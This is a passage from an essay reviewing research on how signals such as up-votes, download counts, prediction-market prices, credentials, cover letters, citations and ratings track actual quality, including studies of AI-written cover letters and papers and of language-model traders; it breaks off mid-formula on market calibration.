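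A fake up-vote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to up-vote it, and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average compared with comments the researchers had left alone. A reader could reasonably take the fake vote for somebody's honest opinion, but her own vote then passed on a signal the researchers had assigned at random.

Fake down-votes had no lasting effect on the average score. In Taylor (2013), *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, one of the researchers explains that some readers followed the down-vote while others voted the comment up to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out. The researchers also checked whether fake votes changed which readers voted. Both kinds of fake vote made people more likely to vote, but the researchers found little evidence that up-votes mainly attracted generous readers, and part of the effect came from people changing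 their opinions.

A 25% higher score probably amounts to less than one extra vote per comment on average. Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* reports that readers voted about 308,000 times, or about three times per comment. When so few people vote, a misleading first vote matters more because there may be no later voters to correct it.

MIT News reports that readers followed fake up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for this. The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that the bias towards positive votes might be peculiar to this site. In a similar experiment, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), random up-votes raised the final ratings of social media posts by 11%. This only partly answers Watts, because the result is for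 posts and the earlier experiment tested comments.

### Songs with false popularity

Watts had already studied how such effects build up over a long series of choices. In 2006, he, Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds set up an online music market where visitors could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the songs, and the researchers used that group's downloads as a measure of the songs' quality. Everyone else entered one of eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

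All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads but ended with different rankings, so a song's rank depended partly on the tastes of whoever happened to arrive first. Seeing the download counts also made the successful songs more successful than they were in the group without counts.

In 2008, Salganik and Watts showed visitors false download counts. After a start-up period, they reversed the ranking by swapping the positions and counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and the 47th, and so on. Visitors then downloaded the weaker songs more often than their quality deserved.

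Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed the data from both studies and argued that the errors were disappearing when the experiments stopped. The upside-down ranking had put a worse song above a better one in 20 of its 24 swapped pairs, and the worse song's lead then shrank in all 20. In both worlds with upside-down rankings, the original number one was again ahead of the original number 48 among the later downloads, by 75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other.

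For the 2006 study, he split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely each half matched the quality ranking. Chance alone keeps the correlation below 1, a perfect match, so he also calculated what the same number of downloads would give if nobody saw any counts. The table shows averages over the eight worlds.

| How the songs appeared | Earlier downloads | Later downloads | Later downloads without counts |
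|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Most popular first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

When the songs were in random order, the distortion had almost disappeared by the second half. When the most popular songs came first, about half of the remaining gap might have closed with more visitors, but the experiment ended too soon to tell. In one of those worlds the distortion got worse, because a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in all the other worlds. Van de Rijt acknowledges that this case conflicts with his argument.

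### Why a false lead usually shrinks

In his explanation, a worse option can keep or increase its share of all choices so far only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least equal to that share. If the probability is lower, the share tends to fall, and the person after that feels a little less pressure to choose the option.

In his example, 15% of people would choose the worse option if left alone, but 95% of the early choosers happened to pick it. If newcomers settle halfway between their own tastes and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it, still a majority but well below 95%. The option's share therefore begins to shrink.

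The shrinking can take a very long time. Extending the example, suppose newcomers give the crowd a weight of w and their own tastes a weight of 1 − w. After N choices in total, the distance between the option's share and 15% is proportional to

1 / N^(1 − w).

If the false lead rests on 100 early choices, this is how many more people have to choose before the better option catches up:

| Weight on the crowd | Further choices needed |
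|---|---|
| 50% | about 420 |
| 80% | about 6,100 |
| 90% | about 390,000 |

The error eventually corrects itself in all three cases, but in the third it would last longer than most music charts do. Van de Rijt accepts that a worse option may stay ahead for a long time, and that someone who can fake popularity might profit in the meantime.

How much weight people give the crowd is therefore crucial, and experiments suggest that it is often modest. In a laboratory test of cascade theory by Goeree and colleagues, discussed by Van de Rijt, participants guessed in turn which of two urns a ball had come from, after seeing one ball themselves and hearing all the earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong, and when 64% were wrong, 57% did. Participants were paid for correct guesses and would often have earned more by copying, but enough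 of them trusted their own ball that the guesses kept adding new information. In a study of online petitions, showing people that more than a million others had signed, instead of fewer than a hundred, raised the share who signed only from 62% to 67%.

Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough for the correction to finish. He paid 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose between two options in each of seven pairs. The pairs included wallpapers, film stars running for president and answers to a visual puzzle. Among participants who saw no counts of earlier choices, between 31% and 41% chose the weaker option. The others saw counts that started with a false lead for the weaker option of about 93% to 7%. The first hundred chose it about half the time. By the end, the better option led in all seven pairs.

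A smaller group saw the same false counts, but each person could choose only from what two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same thing, it was the only option. The weaker option now kept its lead in two of the seven pairs. Van de Rijt concludes that lasting errors come mainly from people never seeing the alternatives and much less from an urge to follow the crowd.

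His case is strong for songs and wallpapers, which thousands of people can compare for themselves. It is weaker for rejected manuscripts, because only two or three reviewers decide, and later readers may never come across the paper and correct the mistake.

He also defines the higher-quality option as the one most people choose when they can't see what others chose. That is reasonable for wallpaper, but on a factual question it means that a crowd that recovers only returns to the answer most of its members would have given separately. If the question misleads most people, that answer is wrong.

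### Random trades in real markets

Traders can profit from correcting a false price, whereas nobody earns anything by correcting a song's false popularity. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested whether this incentive protects a market from manipulation. They ran a laboratory market and paid some traders to push the price up. The price was no less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the manipulation when deciding which offers to accept.

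Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that laboratory markets are unlike real ones. Laboratory traders are usually students, the questions are abstract, such as how many balls are in an urn, and a study can rarely run more than a handful of markets. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore experimented on 817 real markets on Manifold, a website where people bet with a play currency called mana. The questions covered the American election, the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, progress in AI and the Oscars.

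In each market, Rasooly and Rozzi either bought "Yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "No" until it fell by 5 points, or did nothing. They chose at random, so their trades contained no information about the outcome. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

After the bets, prices moved part of the way back, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the three groups of markets still had different average prices after 60 days. If traders had completely undone the bets, those averages would have been the same. Rasooly and Rozzi had expected a much stronger recovery when they planned the study.

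Manifold's pricing method helps explain why traders left so much of the error uncorrected. An automatic dealer holds a stock of "Yes" shares, y, and "No" shares, n. In the simplest case, it prices "Yes" at n/(n + y) and keeps the product y × n constant. Suppose it holds 1,000 of each, so "Yes" costs 0.50 mana. A manipulator who spends 105.5 mana gets 201 "Yes" shares. The dealer then holds about 904.5 "Yes" shares and 1,105.5 "No" shares, and the price is 0.55.

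During the experiment, a dollar bought 100 mana, so moving this market by 5 points cost a little over a dollar. If another trader is sure that the true chance is 50%, she can push the price back to 50% by spending 95.5 mana on 201 "No" shares, which are worth 100.5 mana to her on average. Her expected profit is 5 mana, or 5 cents, which she could use only for more bets or a donation to charity, so few people would research an Oscar category to make this trade.

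To keep the experiment affordable, Rasooly and Rozzi left out every market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or 2 dollars, to move by 5 points, so the sample favoured markets that were easy to move. An average of 27 people had traded in each market when the researchers placed their bets. The results are therefore weak evidence of how long a false price would last in a presidential-election market with millions of dollars at stake.

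Traders may also have believed the new price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, 11 traders have beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and someone pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents. The traders bring it only about 40% of the way back, because they have limited money and don't want to risk too much of it. They bring it back less if they also treat the price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it, and not at all if they adopt it completely. Learning from prices can therefore help a false price last, though it is usually sensible because most trades reflect what somebody thinks.

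This could be why prices recovered more in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site. Traders in those markets could compare Manifold's price with a forecast that the manipulators hadn't touched. Prices also recovered more in markets with more traders and activity. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so a market with many traders may have recovered more for some other reason, such as having an easier question.

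In an earlier experiment at racetracks, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. In contrast to Rasooly and Rozzi's result, any effect on the odds had vanished within about 20 minutes. They suggest that racegoers agree more closely about what the odds should be because races happen so often. Camerer also withdrew his bets, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in the market.

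Play money doesn't seem to fully explain the lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment when Manifold introduced a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, and got broadly similar results. They caution that a larger push might have had a less lasting effect, because a 30-point jump would look more suspicious than a 5-point jump, which looks like a response to news.

### A two-year wait with simulated traders

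Rasooly and Rozzi left out almost all questions that would take more than two years to settle, so their experiment can't show how a long wait affects prices. Testing that with people would require locking up their money for years. Maresca instead used traders simulated by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2.

He ran 400 markets with ten traders in each. The event had either a 5% or a 95% chance of happening, which the traders didn't know. Each trader got $10,000 in pretend money and the results of 200 private random draws, each with the event's true chance of success. After ten rounds of trading, the traders could invest whatever cash they had left. Half the markets settled after four days and half after two years. Over two years, a safe investment would earn 8% and a risky one 20% on average. In half the markets of each length, contracts also earned interest at the safe rate.

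| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. The gap between the final price and the traders' own beliefs grew by almost the same amount, 0.71 points. So the traders were less willing to trade on their estimates, as the theory of locked-up money predicts, but the estimates themselves hadn't become worse.

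The effect on the price was still far smaller than expected. When Maresca adapted Antweiler's theory to his markets, it predicted an error of about 6 points. Page and Clemen found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in real markets with more than 100 days to run, at prices of 20 and 80 cents. Maresca suggests the theory and the earlier data overstate the problem, partly because real events in the distant future are also harder to predict. The effect on participation was much larger. He argues that paying interest might protect long-running markets from manipulation by bringing in more money, but the simulation didn't test this because it had no manipulators.

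The effect may also be small because the simulated traders don't behave like people. Maresca told the model to act as someone with a high or medium tolerance for risk, but it had no savings to lose or rent to pay. In pilot runs he also tried cautious traders, who rarely bought contracts, and he left them out of the main experiment. Cautious people tend to stay out of real markets too, and paying interest is meant partly to draw them in.

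The number of markets also adds less evidence than it seems to, because all 4,000 traders were the same model with different instructions and draws. If GPT-5.2 responds oddly to long waits, every market shares that oddity. Running more markets would measure it more precisely but wouldn't show whether people have it too.

Maresca replies that having money locked up should deter even perfectly rational traders, so it is fair to test the mechanism on a rational machine. He cites research in which markets of language models priced assets roughly as textbook theory predicts and produced weaker bubbles than markets of people. But another study he mentions found that the models' reasoning had limits similar to people's.

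These traders may not have used their information well. A trader who reported the share of successes in her own 200 draws would miss the true chance by about 1.2 points on average, and pooling all ten traders' draws would cut the error to about 0.4 points. Yet even with a four-day wait, the final price was off by 2.0 points, and the error grew during trading in every version of the experiment. Prices this noisy are a poor basis for deciding whether the theory's 6 points or the simulation's 0.72 is closer to what would happen with people.

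## Field records: credentials and reputations against measured quality

Reviewers liked Vernon Smith's paper better when they saw his name on it, but nobody could say which reviewers were right, because nobody knew how good the paper was. To find out how closely a sign tracks quality, researchers need a separate measure of quality that doesn't depend on the sign, such as how much a teacher's pupils learn or how many of a doctor's patients die. Schools and hospitals keep such records for thousands of people. But the signs aren't assigned at random, and a teacher with an impressive credential may also get pupils who were already doing well.

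### Teachers with and without certificates

In the 1999–2000 school year, about 60% of New York City's new teachers had no teaching certificate, which normally took one or two years of full-time study. The city couldn't recruit enough certified teachers. In *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) compared the city's certified teachers with everyone else. Their maths data covered 18,856 teachers and 623,482 pupils in grades four to eight.

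Kane and colleagues found no gap in maths scores between pupils of certified and uncertified teachers when they compared pupils with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, in similar classes and schools. Without those adjustments, pupils of uncertified teachers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance between the city's median pupil and the 45th percentile. But certified teachers tended to work in schools with fewer poor pupils and higher pass rates.

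They made the same comparison for three other groups. Teaching Fellows came through a city programme that took fewer than 15% of applicants and trained them for seven weeks over the summer. Teach for America, a non-profit organisation, recruits selectively and asks for a two-year commitment. International recruits held certificates from their own countries. These are the gaps in maths scores between each group's pupils and those of regularly certified teachers, in standard deviations:

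| Teachers | All pupils | Similar pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Teaching Fellows | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| Teach for America | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| International recruits | −0.48 | −0.03 |

Ranking the groups by their pupils' raw results would have put Teach for America second from bottom, although its teachers did slightly better than certified teachers with similar pupils. In reading, the only gap that chance couldn't easily explain was 0.01, against the Teaching Fellows.

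Individual teachers differed far more than the groups did. Kane and colleagues separated lasting differences from lucky years by checking whether the same teacher's classes repeatedly did better or worse than expected. In elementary schools, the best quarter of maths teachers raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter, about 12 times the largest gap between groups. If international recruits vary in ability about as much as other new teachers do, a randomly chosen certified teacher will be better than a randomly chosen recruit about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups were equally good.

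These teachers had all been hired, though. A principal who hired someone without a certificate may have seen something else she liked, so a certificate could be more informative about all applicants than about those hired. Also, test scores measure only part of what teachers do.

The certificate may have been a weak sign of better teaching at the start. First-year maths teachers without one did 0.017 standard deviations worse than certified beginners, about half of what a teacher typically gains between the first and second years. By the third year the gap had gone, although this pattern could be due to chance. A teacher's results in the first two years were a more reliable guide to later results than the certificate was, which fits Goldman's high opinion of track records.

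Among the Teaching Fellows, college grades and the selectivity of the college also failed to predict how much pupils learned. Kane and colleagues note that earlier research had consistently failed to find that teachers with master's degrees were more effective, even though most pay scales reward the degree. The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards' certificate for experienced teachers has a somewhat better record. Applicants submit a video of themselves teaching and examples of their comments on pupils' work. Several studies found that certificate holders were more effective than comparable teachers, though the differences were small.

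### Doctors' schools and doctors' exam scores

In medicine, we can similarly compare where someone trained with how well they did on a test. Tsugawa, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018), in *Association between physician US News & World Report medical school ranking*, examined 996,212 emergency hospital admissions of Americans aged 65 or over. Emergency patients rarely choose their doctor, so doctors with famous degrees are less likely to attract healthier patients.

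Tsugawa and colleagues studied about 30,000 general internists, according to Advisory Board (2018), a health-care research firm. Patients were equally likely to die whether their doctor had gone to a top-ten medical school or an unranked one. Patients of top-ten graduates were slightly less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers concluded that a school's rank had little or no relation to deaths or readmissions, and they got much the same result with rankings based on schools' research funding or social mission.

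Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied two signs more closely related to the job, both from the end of doctors' hospital training: their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) exam and the ratings they received. The sample was nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors and half a million hospital stays over three years, according to ABIM's announcement, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024).

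The ratings had no detectable link with patient outcomes, but the exam scores did. *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores had an 8% lower death rate within seven days and a 3.5% lower rate within 30 days. They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within a week.

These percentages are small in absolute terms. If about 11% of patients die within 30 days, a 3.5% reduction means about four fewer deaths per thousand patients. An earlier study by Tsugawa's team found a gap of the same size in favour of foreign-trained internists, whose degrees an American patient would be less likely to recognise. According to The Hospitalist, 11.2% of their patients died within 30 days, compared with 11.6% of patients treated by American-trained internists.

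The board that issues the exam helped to produce the favourable result, and Goldman would tell a novice to take that into account. A second study found a similar pattern for a test that practising doctors take to show that they have kept up, but it came from the same board. ACEHP Almanac, a publication for people who run medical education, reports that the top quarter of doctors had 8% fewer patient deaths within seven days than the bottom quarter. High scorers may also be more diligent people who would look after patients well even if the exam tested useless knowledge. That possibility matters more to someone designing a medical course than to a patient, who only wants to know which doctor is safer.

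The figures suggest that a test of skill is a better sign than a school's prestige, although the advantage is modest and the studies looked at different doctors. The way schools are ranked helps explain this. Lincoln Daily News' *Don't pick doctors based on where they went to medical school* lists the factors used, including a school's reputation, research, selectivity and the grades of its incoming students. None of these measures how graduates' patients fare. A rank is also the same for everyone who attended the school, so it misses differences between classmates, just as a certificate misses differences between certified teachers. The exam tests each doctor individually, years after medical school, on the medicine she practises.

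Closeness to the work can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors' supervisors had seen them at work and the supervisors' ratings still didn't predict patients' outcomes. Unlike an exam marker, a supervisor has to keep working with a trainee after giving her a low mark. If that made supervisors lenient, their ratings would hide differences they had noticed. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the ratings may have measured other things.

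A doctor's exam score is a better sign of quality than certification, but patients can't easily use it. They can usually find out whether a doctor is certified but not what she scored, and a doctor who barely passed has the same certificate as one who scored near the top.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Spence's theory predicts that a sign will lose its meaning if everyone can produce it equally easily. Language models have provided a test of this in freelance hiring. Freelancers used to have to read a job description and write a reply themselves, so someone who sent a careful one was probably able or keen. Now a program can write the reply in seconds.

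Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 on Freelancer.com. Applicants named a price and wrote a short cover letter.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it was tailored to the job. A letter got no credit for tailoring if the applicant had copied more than 96% of it from another of their own letters. To measure effort, Galdin and Silbert also recorded the time each applicant took between opening the job description and applying. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants took a minute and a half on average.

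In that period, people who spent longer on their letters tailored them better, even when comparing letters by the same person. All else equal, a letter one standard deviation better tailored than average improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting his price by $26. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored letters, because applicants who wrote them were more likely to finish the job and receive five stars.

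The next table compares this period with the months after March 2024. The first two rows give the price cut that would have improved an applicant's chances by the same amount. The last row is calculated from Galdin and Silbert's estimates for applicants who got the job.

| Effect of one standard deviation more | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring, on employers' choices | $26 | $15 |
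| Reputation score, on employers' choices | $28 | $46 |
| Tailoring, on the chance of a five-star result | +5 points | 0 points |

The letters' scores varied more than before, but they no longer helped employers predict how the job would go. Letters from the website's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points, against 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among people who used the tool, those who spent longer on an application had lower scores, perhaps because editing removed some of what the tool had put in. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

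In both periods, someone who had spent twice as long on the application was about 3 percentage points more likely to earn five stars. Effort was still a good sign, but employers had lost their only way of seeing it, as one would expect if letters had worked as Spence's signals do.

Other things changed in the same months, so it is hard to attribute everything to the letters. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and programmers could use AI for the coding as well as for the letter. Galdin and Silbert also have job outcomes only for the people who were hired. An employer who chose someone with a poor letter may have had another good reason to do so, which would make letters look less informative than they were. The timing does support their account. The average score for letters by the same workers rose sharply when the website introduced its writing tool in April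 2023, and the advantage of a tailored letter shrank over the same period.

The researchers built a model of the market based on Spence's and simulated it without letters to isolate the effect of losing the signal. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers still came out ahead, but by less than 1%, because they also paid about 5% less. The researchers inferred ability from workers' prices and effort rather than measuring it, so these percentages depend on the model's accuracy. The percentages also describe a market where letters are worthless. Real employers still gave letters some weight in 2024, although by then tailoring didn't predict results.

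*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same website and also found that cover letters had become less informative and that employers had shifted weight to workers' reputations from past work on the platform. Reputation continued to predict five-star results after letters had stopped doing so. But the stars an employer gives may partly reflect the reputation that led her to hire the worker, just as reviewers' opinions of Smith's paper partly reflected his name. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and the other visible facts about workers accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

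The change is also hard on beginners. They have no past work to show, so a careful letter was one of the few ways they could stand out. The share of applicants who had never been hired on the site rose from 71% before ChatGPT to 84% afterwards. Cui and colleagues warn that the damage could be greater in job markets where employers have no record of applicants' past work.

### Polished prose in scientific papers

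Scientific writing may have lost some of its value as a sign in the same way. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They looked for the ones written with AI by comparing the words in each abstract with those GPT-3.5 used when asked to rewrite older abstracts.

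They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers without signs of AI, more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among papers with signs of AI, it went with a lower chance. The pattern was the same in all three archives they studied, which cover fields from physics to law. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, including those it rejected.

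Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research. This goes somewhat further than their data, because publication isn't an independent measure of quality. Reviewers read the prose as well as the results, and if they had learned to recognise and dislike machine writing, elaborate AI-assisted papers would do badly even if the research was sound. Any such dislike would have been specific to machine writing, since complex prose was still associated with publication in the other papers.

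AI-assisted writing is also hard to detect. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) tested four common AI detectors on abstracts before and after language models had polished them. One of the detectors flagged 2 of the 100 originals as machine-written and 1 of the 100 polished by the DeepSeek model. Kusumegi and colleagues used a different method, but they accept that it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit AI output. Their "AI-assisted" group may therefore consist largely of people who didn't edit much. Those people may also be careless in their research, in which case the result would apply to them and not to AI assistance in general.

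Even so, readers should now be more wary of taking fluent prose as a sign of careful work. The data stop in mid-2024, before more capable models arrived, and AI use was already common. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) studied over 1.1 million papers and estimated that by September 2024 language models had modified text in up to 22% of computer-science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers.

Researchers who began using AI posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar researchers who didn't, depending on the archive, and the increase was generally largest for people who probably didn't grow up speaking English. The effort of writing good English had never been a fair test of their science, because it reflected where they were born, much as a test score in Frankel and Kartik's theory can reflect who had a coach. Losing this sign could still make judgments fairer if readers looked more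 closely at the research. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that busy editors will instead rely on authors' names and universities, which put the unknown author at a disadvantage with Smith's and Inoua's reviewers.

### Publication counts and citations

A scientist's standing rests partly on how many papers she has published and how often others cite them. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analysed records of more than 120 million papers and found that the number published each year grew fortyfold, from about 174,000 in 1950 to over 7 million in 2014.

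Much of the growth comes from the large increase in the number of scientists, so it doesn't show that each paper is worth less. Changes in the papers are more revealing. They became shorter, listed more authors and references, and cited their authors' own work more. Suppose five researchers each write two papers a year alone. If they put all five names on all ten papers, each has ten publications a year, though the group has done no more research. A hiring committee that gave ten papers the same weight as a generation ago would overrate all five researchers.

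Real collaboration also produces longer author lists, since some experiments need hundreds of people. Fire and Guestrin see the trends as evidence of Goodhart's law, with researchers aiming at the measures. Their records show that a publication count means different things in different decades and fields, but they had no separate measure of the papers' quality, so they couldn't tell how much less closely the count tracks good research.

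For a small number of papers, replication provides a measure of quality. If other researchers repeat an experiment and don't get the same result, the original finding is more likely to be wrong. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of findings that large replication projects had tested, all from psychology, economics and general science journals. The findings that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. The gap remained after the failures became public, and few of the later papers that cited a failed finding mentioned the failure.

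Their explanation is that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence for a more interesting result. A simple example shows how this could make a high citation count a sign of lower reliability. Suppose that half of all submitted papers are interesting, half are sound, and the two qualities are unrelated. If a journal rejects only papers that are neither, all the dull papers it publishes are sound, but only half the interesting ones are. If people mostly cite interesting papers, the journal's most cited papers will be its least reliable.

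This would make citations a misleading sign for someone comparing papers within a journal, but it wouldn't show that uncited work elsewhere is more reliable. The replication projects covered a limited set of experiments, mostly in social science, and a single failed replication can be mistaken. A few very popular papers can also strongly affect an average. The safest conclusion is that a high citation count in these fields doesn't guarantee that a finding is true. It measures how much other researchers have used or discussed a result, which they may do for years without checking it.

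### Famous forecasters and five-star workers

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and compared the predictions with what happened over the following years. The experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

Tetlock attributed much of this to how the experts thought. Those who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily. But a single big idea makes for a more confident, memorable interview than a cautious list of considerations. If he is right, the media picked experts for a quality that went with being wrong, and fame itself didn't make them worse. We can't infer from his study whether famous surgeons or engineers are worse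 than obscure ones, because more of the people who make them famous can see their results.

Tetlock's findings also support part of Scott Alexander's suspicion of prominent sources, though for a different reason. Alexander blamed political pressure. Tetlock's pundits were mostly free of that pressure, but their audiences preferred the less accurate kind of expert.

Customers have the advantage of having seen the work they rate, but an honest bad rating can be unpleasant to give. A client who marks a freelancer down may damage his livelihood or start an argument, and usually gains nothing. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* (2022) that ratings in an online labour market had risen over the years until most workers had nearly perfect scores. Raters felt pressure to give marks that wouldn't hurt the worker, and as the average rose, the mark needed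 to avoid hurting a worker rose too.

Better work might also have raised the scores. To separate the two explanations, Filippas and colleagues looked at clients' private feedback, which the workers couldn't see. It hadn't improved the way the public ratings had, so better work can't explain the whole rise.

This kind of reluctance makes a spotless record much weaker evidence of quality. Suppose a good freelancer satisfies 90% of clients and a poor one satisfies 60%. If every dissatisfied client leaves a bad mark, a good worker has a 12% chance of a spotless record after 20 jobs, and a poor worker has a chance of about 1 in 27,000. A spotless record then nearly proves the worker is good. If only one dissatisfied client in ten leaves a bad mark, the chances become 82% and 44%, and a spotless record less than doubles the odds that the worker is good.

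| | Good worker spotless after 20 jobs | Poor worker spotless after 20 jobs | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dissatisfied clients complain | 12% | 0.004% | over 3,000 |
| One in ten complains | 82% | 44% | 1.9 |

A perfect score is rare and very informative in the first market, but most workers in the second have one. Bad marks are much rarer in the second market, but a customer who knows how reluctant people are to complain can still learn from them. In this example, a complaint is four times as likely to be about a poor worker in either market.

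*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes an earlier study of eBay, which found that feedback was overwhelmingly positive and that buyers and sellers largely returned each other's ratings. Fear of retaliation is one reason for this. Sites can also discourage criticism on purpose. Stack Overflow takes a reputation point from anyone who votes down an answer, to deter people from doing it without good cause. The penalty probably prevents some malicious votes, but it also applies to honest readers who would have warned others about a bad answer.

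The effort of writing a cover letter made it informative, because people who were more able or more willing to do the job put more effort in. That signal was lost when letters became effortless to write. By contrast, the discomfort of criticising someone mostly removes information from ratings, because it doesn't depend in any useful way on whether the criticism is correct. Making honest ratings easier to give, for example by keeping them private, would probably restore a good signal.

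### Large research fields

A larger community should produce more honest criticism because it has more potential critics, but its members also have more to read. A scientist who reads 200 papers a year can cover one in five new papers in a field that publishes 1,000 a year, but only one in 500 in a field that publishes 100,000. She has to choose most of what she reads by some visible sign, and a paper's citation count is an obvious one.

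Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined citations across many fields and decades. They found that as a field published more papers each year, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already well cited. The list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it. Those that did tended to join quickly, rather than gradually as more people came across them.

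Chu and Evans think that researchers facing a flood of papers don't have time to understand unfamiliar ideas, so they rely on well-known work. They also think that competition between so many new papers stops any one of them from attracting enough attention. This resembles an information cascade, but the results could also have other causes. Fields tend to grow as they get older, and researchers in an older field may already have made its most important discoveries. Chu and Evans compared fields of different sizes and the same fields as they grew, but nobody can enlarge fields at random to test the effect of size.

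Their data show slower turnover in large fields, but not that large fields are more often wrong. The data measure success only by citations, and a list of top-cited papers that never changes may be full of excellent work. People should keep citing a statistical method that works, and an outsider couldn't tell it from a mistaken result that everyone repeats out of habit by looking at citation counts alone. To show that large fields are more often wrong, someone would need to check whether the papers they overlook are as sound or as useful as the ones they keep citing, and whether this is less true of small fields.

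There is some indirect evidence that early citations miss good work. Prost describes a study by Wang and colleagues which found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but that recognition came late and more often from other fields than from their own. Anyone who judged those papers by their first few years of citations would have underrated them. Scientists eventually corrected the mistake, as van de Rijt's music listeners had begun to do. If large fields make that correction slower, a promising idea could look like a failure for much of its author's career, and a committee would decide whether to give her tenure before the correction came.

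## Field records: prediction markets against outcomes

Many betting contracts settle within weeks, whereas a scientist may wait half a career to learn whether her neglected idea was right. Exchanges have now settled hundreds of thousands of these contracts, and each provides a series of prices to compare with the outcome.

### How to check a probability

On the evening of 5 November 2024, a contract that paid a dollar if Donald Trump won the American presidential election cost about 62 cents. He won, but a single result can refute a price only if the price was exactly zero or a dollar. His win doesn't show that 62 cents was right or too low, and a loss wouldn't have shown that it was too high, because an event with a 62% chance fails to happen 38% of the time. The result does slightly support a forecaster who had put Trump's chance at 90%, since his win was 0.90/0.62 = 1.45 times as likely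 under her forecast as under the market's.

Researchers measure calibration over many contracts, for example by counting how many of those that traded at 62 cents paid out. With 100 independent contracts, luck alone typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 2,400 contracts.

Many prediction market contracts are not independent, because one election can settle dozens of them at once. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi came from 6,609 contracts, which covered only about 850 events. When Le accounted for this overlap, the margins of error were about 50 times as wide as they would have been if every trade were independent.

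Good calibration alone doesn't make prices useful. About 38% of the Kalshi contracts ended as "Yes", so an exchange that priced every contract at 38 cents would be perfectly calibrated, but its prices wouldn't show which events were more likely than others. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the price in dollars and the outcome, with "Yes" counted as 1 and "No" as 0. Lower scores are better, and this exchange would score 0.24.

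### Prices too close to 50%

Le summarised the calibration of each kind of contract in one number, b. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1. Leaving aside any general tilt towards "Yes" or "No", which Le estimated separately, b is the power that best fits

actual odds = (odds implied by the price)^b.

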